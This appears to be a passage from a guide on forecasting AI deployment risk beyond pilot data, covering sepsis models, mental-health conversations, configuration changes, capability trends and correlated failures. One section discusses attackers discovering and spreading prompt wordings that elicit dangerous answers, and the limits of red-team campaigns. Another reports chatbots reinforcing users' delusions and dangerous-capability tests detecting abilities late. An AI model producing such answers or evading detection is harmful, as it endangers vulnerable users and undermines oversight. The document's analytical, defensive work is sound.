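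Patel and colleagues combined the external studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. Somebody forecasting the model's performance at a tenth hospital should pay at least as much attention to the spread of results as to the average, since the worst of the nine was barely better than chance. But performance does not always drop when a model is used outside the developer's own sites. Epic's model for predicting when a patient's condition will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79 in external studies and 0.80 in the company's own.

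In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's was 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones this time.

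The new version still behaved differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases than it expected. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

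Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that used the published AUC to forecast how many cases it would catch would first have to subtract such cases.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

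### Small shares of a very large number

Some groups of users are so small that a pilot may include none of their members, but a popular product will serve many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

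If a pilot had 1,000 users who resembled ChatGPT's, there would be a 50% chance that none showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a 22% chance that none showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. A pilot among employees may be even less likely to include such users, since people in a crisis are often off work.

Reweighting requires each group's share of requests, which can be very different from its share of users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them. If the same held for the advice assistant, it would receive about 1,000 such messages a day at launch. If it answered 5% of them dangerously, it would give 50 dangerous answers a day, compared with the 10 a day assumed earlier for the public as a whole.

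OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and its users change, and that some people appear in more than one category. Its detection system has to allow some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged just 5 users in every 10,000, those mistakes would account for most of the 0.07%. It also misses some people, so the true share could be higher.

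The medical news service epocrates reports an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. The definitions differ, so this figure neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's. Many people who seek such help are not in an emergency.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new shares. If the old shares still hold, they would imply about 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

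These are numbers of people at risk. To estimate how many of them the chatbot harms, a forecaster also needs to know how often it responds badly, but OpenAI has published only relative figures for real use. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut the rate of undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about suicide and in those about severe mental illness. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them. The clinicians it consulted also agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses.

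Newer evidence has the same gap. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. It reported in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by drawing on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with chatbots. But it designed many of these users as difficult cases, so multiplying the percentages by OpenAI's 560,000 people would not reliably estimate how many are harmed.

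### People who look for failures

Attackers are hard to treat as one more group with a share and a failure rate, because they search for failures instead of coming across them by accident, as ordinary users do. When one attacker finds a request that works, others can copy it.

Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the advice assistant give a dangerous answer 20% of the time. If people chose their wordings at random, about 100 of the 10 million daily requests would use it, and 20 of those would get a dangerous answer. Now suppose 500 people search for such a wording, each making 200 random attempts a day. Together they would try it about once a day, and within a month it would almost certainly work for at least one of them. If that person posts it online and 10,000 people a day try it, the assistant will give 2,000 dangerous answers a day instead of 20.

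In this example, the model hasn't changed, but the wording has gone from 0.001% of requests to 0.1% because people discovered that it works. A forecast based on a random sample from before the discovery could be 100 times too low, even if the sample measured the old share perfectly. Real attackers would probably need fewer attempts, since they can learn from each refusal.

Published forecasts of misuse mostly leave out attackers who adapt. When *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the paper considers only attackers who do not change their approach, so its results are a poor guide to those who do.

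The number of attackers also depends on the product's success. A fraud that fools one reader in 10,000 would have one victim a day in the assistant's pilot and 1,000 a day after launch, so it might be worth a criminal's time only after launch. A lower price also makes attacks more worthwhile, because each failed attempt costs less. The share of users who are attackers in the pilot, which may well be zero, therefore can't be used to predict the share a year later.

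A developer can learn something about attackers from a red-team exercise, in which skilled people try to make the system fail. If they succeed, the developer knows that the failure is possible and roughly how much time and skill it took. The developer can also give the same team equal time with two versions of the system to see which is harder to break, although the team may do better the second time because of what it learned the first time.

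If they do not succeed, the result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because under Kaur's rule each campaign counts as only one trial, however many attempts it includes. After ten campaigns without a success, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, up to 260 of 1,000 equally capable attackers could succeed after launch, and even one success would be enough if the other attackers copied it.

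Even that limit applies only to attackers who resemble the red team. Some will have more time, better tools or knowledge that nobody had during the exercise. A red-team report is more useful if it states who took part, how long they had, what access they had and whether they could share their discoveries. But it cannot show how many people will attack the system or how hard they will try.

The developer can forecast misuse separately from ordinary failures and state its assumption about the attackers. For example, it might forecast 20 dangerous answers a day from the risky wording if nobody publishes it, and 2,000 a day if somebody does and 10,000 people a day copy it. Averaging the two forecasts would hide the assumption that matters most, which is whether the wording spreads. Keeping them separate also lets the developer estimate the benefit of detecting a popular attack quickly. If it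 blocked the wording one day after it spread instead of ten, it would prevent about 18,000 dangerous answers.

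## Allow for new versions, tools and permissions

By the public launch, the advice assistant may differ from the version staff used in the pilot. Its developer might have installed a newer model, connected web search, and stopped having staff check answers before users see them. A test result applies to a specific configuration of the model, its standing instructions, tools, memory, permissions, filters and human supervision. Changing any of these can make earlier results a poor guide, even if the model stays the same.

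Two of Anthropic's products are the same model in different configurations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos. A test of how often Fable helps with cyberattacks measures the model and its safeguards together, so the result would not apply to Mythos. Results from Mythos may apply better to Fable, because if Mythos can't complete a dangerous task, Fable probably can't either.

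Removing human review can raise the failure rate without any change to the software. Suppose staff read the assistant's drafts during the pilot and stop four out of five dangerous ones. If users see one dangerous answer per million requests, the model is writing five. At 10 million requests a day, a launch without review would produce 50 dangerous answers a day instead of 10. A developer that logged only the answers users saw could not foresee this increase.

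Adding memory to an assistant can cause it to repeat a mistake. An assistant that mistakes a child's weight in pounds for kilograms might recommend one wrong dose if it has no memory, but with memory it might store the wrong weight and use it every time the parent asks about medicine. Tests that consist of a single conversation can't detect this repetition.

### List the changes and the evidence they break

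Lavin and colleagues' readiness levels send a changed system back to Level 7 or earlier. That is a useful rule, but a developer also needs to know which results it can keep. It can start by listing every change it plans to make during the period of the forecast. For each change, it then identifies the results that depended on the old arrangement and chooses tests to replace them. The assistant's list might look like this:

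| Planned change | Evidence it breaks | Evidence that survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | All measured failure rates; the line fitted to the riskiest prompts | Recorded requests; the definition of failure | Replay the recordings; measure the riskiest prompts again |
| Web search | Failure rates for questions the assistant now looks up | Rates for other questions, if a sample confirms them | Replay with search switched on; add misleading web pages |
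| Memory | Rates from single conversations | Rates for a user's first conversation | Conversations spread over several sessions |
| Paying bills without asking | Estimates of harm that relied on the user noticing a mistake | Accuracy of written advice | Trials with simulated accounts |
| No staff review | Rates measured after review | Rates measured before review | Count failures in the unreviewed drafts |

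Changes can also interact. A false claim on a web page might spoil one answer if the assistant has only web search, but if it also has memory, it could store the claim and repeat it for months. Testing each feature separately would miss this, so the last round of tests should use the exact configuration the company plans to launch.

The developer should also decide in advance which changes will trigger a new forecast, because once a feature is ready there will be pressure to call it minor. Some triggers can be measurements, such as a 50% rise in misleading answers in a replay of the pilot's 300,000 requests. The old version would give about 44 misleading answers in that replay, and a version that was 50% worse would give about 65. Chance would seldom produce such a large gap.

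The same replay does not work for detecting a rise in dangerous answers, because it would probably contain none even if their rate had doubled. For rare failures, the trigger has to be the change itself, such as any new model or any tool that can spend money or send messages. The list of triggers should include changes made by other companies, since a supplier may update a model or a search tool on its own schedule.

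### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's account of an earlier version of the guidance, notes that these plans may particularly suit devices designed to evolve.

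For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals. The plan could specify the test set, the lowest acceptable accuracy, and what the company will do if the new version does worse for some patients. The FDA would judge the test before anyone knew the result, which would make it harder for the company to choose a test that its new version happens to pass.

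The approach is easiest to apply when the manufacturer can describe a change narrowly. For example, retraining on more scans leaves the software with the same job. A new general-purpose language model may have abilities that its developer did not plan, so anyone writing a plan a year earlier could specify which tests to run but would struggle to assess the model's impact.

### When an old safety record still counts

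Suppose the assistant handles 300,000 requests in a 30-day pilot without giving a dangerous answer, and the developer then changes the assistant. Ignoring the pilot would waste evidence, but counting it in full would mean assuming that the change did not increase the risk. Some safety standards allow "proven in use" arguments based on past operation, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, points out that these standards do not specify how much weight the old evidence should have.

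In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) calculate this weight under an assumption they call unconditional improvement. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, they assume the new version's rate is no higher with probability φ. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which updates on evidence while assuming the least favourable prior belief consistent with what is known.

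Let r be the highest acceptable failure rate, and let ε be a lower rate that the developer already had some confidence each version would meet. If the old version has a very long record without failures, and the new version has handled n requests without one, the developer can have at least this much confidence that the new version's failure rate is no higher than r:

confidence = φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − r)^n]

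When n is 0, this equals φ. The old version's record of safe operation, however long, can't alone justify more confidence in the new version than the developer has that the change did no harm.

For the assistant, suppose r is 1 in 10,000, ε is 1 in 100,000, and the developer began with 50% confidence that each version would meet the lower rate. The pilot is then long enough for the formula to be almost exact.

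| Confidence that the change did no harm (φ) | Clean requests needed for 95% confidence | Clean requests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 27,000 |
| 70% | 23,000 | 42,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 51,000 |

A developer that ignored the pilot would need 33,000 clean requests to reach 95% confidence. With φ at 90%, the pilot's record saves about 25,000 of those, or two and a half days of staff use. If the developer has doubts and lowers φ to 70%, the saving falls to about 10,000 requests, and at 50% there is no saving.

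Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a day at launch. If r and ε were both ten times lower, the new version would need ten times as many clean requests, and the pilot would be too short to raise confidence to φ in the first place.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* for predictions of how long a system will run without failure. Evidence from the old version helps most while experience with the new version is limited, and its value depends on the strength of the analysis of the change.

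### Why a new model is a harder case than a new filter

The case for unconditional improvement is strongest when the new version can fail only where the old one would have failed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The assistant's equivalent would be a filter that can only withhold answers. φ would still be below 100% because the analysis could be wrong. For example, a faulty filter might cut off the warning at the end of an answer. The filter might also withhold useful advice from someone having a heart attack, so the argument covers dangerous answers but not failures to help.

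When a developer replaces the model, it has weaker grounds for believing that the new version is at least as safe. The developer may know that newer models are usually safer than older ones, but this may not be true of the particular replacement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assessor knows only that systems built by stricter methods usually turn out to be no less safe than those built by weaker ones.

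Under this weaker assumption, more evidence that the old version is reliable can reduce confidence in the new one. A 90% overall chance of improvement might be an average over cases where the old version is poor and replacing it nearly always helps, and cases where it is excellent and replacing it often does harm. A long record without failures suggests that the old version is excellent, so replacing it is more likely to be a mistake. In one of their examples, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has completed about 500 million uses without failure, then starts to fall.

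A new version may not improve on every kind of failure. For example, OpenAI measured less help with violent crime but more hateful content from GPT-5.4 than from GPT-5.2. The developer therefore needs a separate φ for each item in the risk profile.

A safer component can also make the whole system less safe. Suppose the old model writes 10 dangerous answers per million requests, and a filter trained on its mistakes catches 9 of them. A new model writes only 4, but they are kinds the filter wasn't trained on, and it catches 2. Users now see 2 dangerous answers per million requests instead of 1.

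If a developer can't support any particular φ, it has to rely on the new version's own record. Salako and Muhammad (2026) likewise state that their results in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* apply only between significant updates or changes of environment, unless an assessor extends the calculation to cover the change. Significant updates include further training and a new decision threshold.

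### Forecasting what later versions can do

Replay and repeated tests can assess a new version once it exists. A forecast for the next year or two also has to allow for versions that nobody has built yet, which may be able to do things the current one cannot. Forecasters usually start from the trend in measured ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that the record rose by 14 points a year. The rate was 6 points a year for earlier models, which did not reason step by step before answering.

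Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave its score as 174 two days later. The line, fitted to data from September 1, had projected about 168 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. At 14 points a year, the line would not have reached 174 until April 2027, about five months after the release.

One score at the edge of the interval is weak evidence that the trend has changed, because recent scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction and progress is uneven. On September 1 the trend line was at about 165, but the record was still 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. A forecaster who lowered the line because of this gap would have underestimated the November score by even more.

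The arrival of reasoning models caused a much larger forecasting error. If the older trend of 6 points a year had continued, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144 instead of 162.5. A trend line's prediction interval is based on how far past models fell from the line, so it does little to account for a new technique that changes the slope.

A forecast of the index can also overstate or understate risk. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of the index. But a model could also acquire one dangerous ability without much effect on an average of many benchmarks. The trend can help a developer decide when to test for dangerous abilities, but only the tests can show whether a model has them.

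### How far tests can fall behind

Those tests may detect a dangerous ability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect that a model has reached it. If a model has passed a threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is

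chance of missing it = e^(−s)

where s is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. If the sensitivity is 1 per level, a model one level past the threshold has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and a model two levels past has a 14% chance. If there are no tests in that range, s is 0 and the tests are certain to miss it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late a detection can be.

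Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds the cost of testing. The model uses data on time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The simulation has four main inputs:

1. **Ability.** The time horizon doubles every 7 months from 2025 to 2030.
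2. **Cost.** Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of having an AI system attempt it.
3. **A full evaluation.** It includes tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.
4. **A budget.** If there is too little money for a full evaluation, the evaluators drop the most difficult tasks first.

Bova then simulated evaluations every three months and recorded when each method detected that AI systems had reached a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days.

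One method was a weighted score, which extends the usual percentage of tasks solved by giving more points for success on longer tasks. It worked well with close to a full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the threshold late or, in a growing share of simulations, not at all, because a system can't earn points for tasks that the evaluators have dropped.

The other was METR's method, which fits a curve to the success rate at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It showed no such lag, even with large budget cuts, because the decline in success across the easier tasks indicates where the curve would cross 50%.

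With these inputs, the cost of a full evaluation doubles every 7 months. A fixed budget that covered the full evaluation at the start would cover only a tenth of it after 23 months. Because the longest tasks cost the most, the evaluators would then have to drop nearly every task longer than about a tenth of the original maximum length. The budget would fall short sooner if ability grew faster, as METR has estimated for Anthropic's recent models.

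The simulation probably makes METR's method look more accurate than it is. The simulated systems' success rates follow the same type of curve that the method fits, and all the curves have the same slope, whereas Bova found that the slopes varied considerably in the real data. If success rates on long tasks are unexpectedly low or high, estimates based on easier tasks will be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) accepts any way of estimating these curves as long as forecasters check them against data not used in the fit. It also describes METR's 228 tasks as broadly related to software engineering, so a time horizon may be a poor guide to other abilities, such as persuasion.

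### Safety policies that act on expected progress

If tests detect an ability late, a policy that applies only after a test result may leave too little time to build safeguards. Some policies therefore apply when a company expects a model to reach a threshold. An earlier version of OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, covered models that had reached or "are forecasted to reach" critical risk, as measured before safeguards are applied. In either case, OpenAI said it would concentrate on solving the safety problems. The same article found many of the commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vague.

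Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models.

A company that acts on a forecast has more time to prepare, but outsiders can't check a forecast by repeating a test. The company could also forecast slow progress whenever safeguards would be expensive. The policy is easier to apply consistently if it states a probability and a period, such as "we will start work on the safeguards if there is a 10% chance of needing them within three months".

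How early a company prepares depends on the probability at which it chooses to act. Epoch's September fit gave about a 5% chance of a score of 174 or more in mid-November. A company that needed new safeguards at that score, but acted only on chances of 10% or more, would not have started in time. Acting on a 5% chance would have given it about two months to prepare, but would also lead to more false alarms over the years.

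The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for forecasts of this kind. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

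## Look for harms that depend on how many copies are in use

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the average number of failures, but it doesn't show whether the failures will be spread out or happen at once. A city can cope more easily with one stalled driverless car a day for 300 days than with 300 on one day.

Suppose N copies of a system are in use, each with probability p of failing on a given day. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the copies always fail together. The average number of failures is still Np, but correlation increases the variance:

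variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the daily totals vary. With 10,000 copies and p = 0.001, the average is 10 failures a day. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 failures. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 32.

Very different patterns fit that second figure. About 7 copies might fail on each of 99 days out of 100, and about 325 on the remaining day. Or about 10 might fail on almost every day, but all 10,000 on one day in 100,000. So a forecaster who knows r still has to find out what could make copies fail together and how many it would affect.

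A pilot can easily miss the correlation. With 10 copies, an r of 0.01 raises the standard deviation by only 4%. In the first pattern, a 30-day pilot would have a 74% chance of including no bad days, in which case the developer would also underestimate the average. The advice assistant is more sensitive to correlation because it handles so many requests. At 10 million requests a day and one dangerous answer per million, a correlation of 0.00001 between requests would raise the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32 dangerous answers a day.

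When failures cluster, a clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a sudden change in driving conditions causing a run of mistakes. It finds that an assessor should sometimes be less confident in a system after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a clean record may only mean that the bad conditions haven't occurred yet.

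Four mechanisms can make harm depend on the number of copies:

| Mechanism | Sign in a pilot | Way to forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Failures minutes apart, or the same mistake for different users | List the shared components and disable each one in a test |
| Overload of a shared backup | Waiting times that rise faster than requests | Queue calculation; load test with the staffing planned for launch |
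| Interaction between AI agents | Agents that repeat each other's errors or block each other | Run many copies together in a simulation |
| Feedback | Users or institutions that change their routines to suit the system | Simulate a market or institution that responds; write scenarios |

### Copies that share a weakness

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

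A developer can look for shared causes during a pilot by logging when and why each copy fails. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults in a fleet of 96 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network problem and affected 18 robots, while nine hardware faults affected six. The next step would be to check when the faults occurred, because one network interruption that stops 18 robots is a bigger warning than 18 separate memory problems.

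Language models can share gaps in their knowledge even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Changing to a better model from another supplier may therefore leave the same weakness in place.

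Kim and colleagues measured whether models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the r in the variance formula depends on whether they are wrong on the same inputs. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

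Kohli applies the same correction used for similar test prompts and finds that the nine judges are worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit when checking product data, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding one with a new prompt.

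Correlated errors matter when a developer uses one model to check another. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, two judges would both be wrong on about 11% of items, but with a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on about 19%.

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated its effects on hiring, with up to 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, and 75% if all the firms had used one model that ranked applicants consistently.

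Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because good judges should agree about who is qualified. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that applicants can benefit on average, since firms still hire a similar number of people and those with several offers have more choice. So the hiring simulation is better evidence that decisions will be correlated than that applicants as a whole will be worse off.

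Similar outputs also don't always come from similar reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site for data science contests, and found that AI assistants seemed to standardise style and default settings while approaches to the problems stayed varied. A forecaster should therefore measure correlation for the specific failure being forecast.

### How a power cut stalled Waymo's cars

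On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, and the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their normal number and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

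Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

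The harm came from where and when the cars stopped. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's hotline for emergency services, a second backup, also became overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A forecast based only on crashes, where Waymo compares well with human drivers, would have missed these problems.

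Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. Each request still made sense for a single car, but the cars shared one pool of workers.

### Why a small fleet would not have revealed the problem

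Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. How often the cars need remote help is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned would disclose this, so the request rates in the following calculation are invented.

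The average number of workers needed at once is

A = requests per minute × minutes of work per request

Suppose each car normally sends one request an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars then keeps 50 workers busy. If a blackout causes 800 of those cars to each send an extra request every 20 minutes, it adds 40 requests a minute, or 2,400 an hour. That rate is consistent with 7,000 crossings over the whole day.

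By comparison, a pilot with 60 cars might have five workers, since a small team needs spare people for busy moments. A blackout across a third of the city would affect 20 of the pilot's cars.

| | Pilot | Full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60 | 3,000 |
| Workers on duty | 5 | 70 |
| Workers needed on an ordinary day | 1 | 50 |
| Cars in the blackout | 20 | 800 |
| Workers needed in the blackout | 2 | 90 |

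Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to calculate the chance that a request has to wait. With c workers, and A less than c, it is

chance of waiting = X / (X + S)

where X = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A), and S is the sum of A^i / i! for i from 0 to c − 1.

In the pilot's blackout, 6% of requests would have to wait, and the average delay over all requests would be about one second. In the full fleet, A is greater than c, so the queue initially grows by 20 requests a minute. The queue levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests, and by then the average wait is between five and six minutes.

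A smaller outage would not have given much warning either. If it affected 200 of the full fleet's cars, the number of workers needed would rise from 50 to 60, and the average delay would still be about a second. The trouble starts when an outage affects more than 400 cars, because their extra requests then use up all the spare capacity.

The pilot copes because it has one worker for every 12 cars, compared with one for every 43 in the full fleet. A pilot with 300 cars and seven workers would have almost the same ratio as the fleet. If a blackout affected 80 of its cars, it would need nine workers, so the queue would grow. A developer can therefore learn more from a pilot by running it for a few hours with the staffing ratio planned for launch. The developer also has to simulate the blackout, because a short pilot is unlikely to include a real one.

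Waymo told Senator Markey in a 2026 letter that it plans staffing from projected mileage and records of requests by city and time of day. These records predict demand on an ordinary Saturday well, but they can't predict a surge larger than any they contain.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024), published 17 months before the power cut, contains a similar calculation. If all US driving were automated and each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators would be enough for the whole country. But Boston alone would produce 147,000 requests if every car on its roads needed help at once.

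### Agents and institutions that react to each other

Copies can also cause problems for one another. In San Francisco, some stalled Waymo cars blocked other Waymo cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Agents based on language models can lead one another to the same answer through the text they exchange. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this conformity from failures that agents share because they run on the same base model. A developer could test which of the two is causing shared errors by hiding the agents' answers from each other. If the errors disappear, conformity was probably the cause.

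*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) includes several experiments on groups of agents. Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that groups of language models settled on shared conventions without central coordination. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had language models play games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. People adapted to this reward, but the models' choices stayed as similar as before.

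For example, suppose a clinic has ten time slots for 100 patients each, and the advice assistant tells everyone that 3 pm is the quietest. In a pilot with 20 users, this is good advice. If 1,000 users follow it, there is no room for 900 of them, even though the assistant gave each of them the same answer that worked in the pilot.

Institutions may then respond in ways that reduce the harm or prolong it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which language models acted as the customers, and prices, capacities and ratings changed in response to their choices. On the first day, the models' choices were as concentrated as earlier theory predicted. Whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. In the clinic example, a booking system that showed which slots were full would spread people out within minutes, but a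 clinic that added staff at 3 pm and cut them at other times would make the assistant's advice harder to reverse.

Feedback through training data is slower. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that flaws can spread when AI-generated material becomes training data or input for other AI systems. If the advice assistant invents a legal deadline and users copy it onto websites, a later version with web search may cite those pages as evidence. A one-month pilot would probably end before this happened, but the developer could still test for it by adding pages with the assistant's past mistakes to a private copy of its search results.

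### How scale can reduce risk

Rare problems show up sooner when more copies are in use. If the advice assistant gives one dangerous answer per million requests and engineers need five examples to find the cause, they would wait about 500 days for those examples during the pilot but half a day after launch.

Faster discovery doesn't mean fewer people are harmed. The five examples occur in either case, and if the repair takes a week, the public receives about 70 further dangerous answers in that time, compared with an expected 0.07 in the pilot. Scale helps most with failures that the developer can detect quickly and that do little damage each time.

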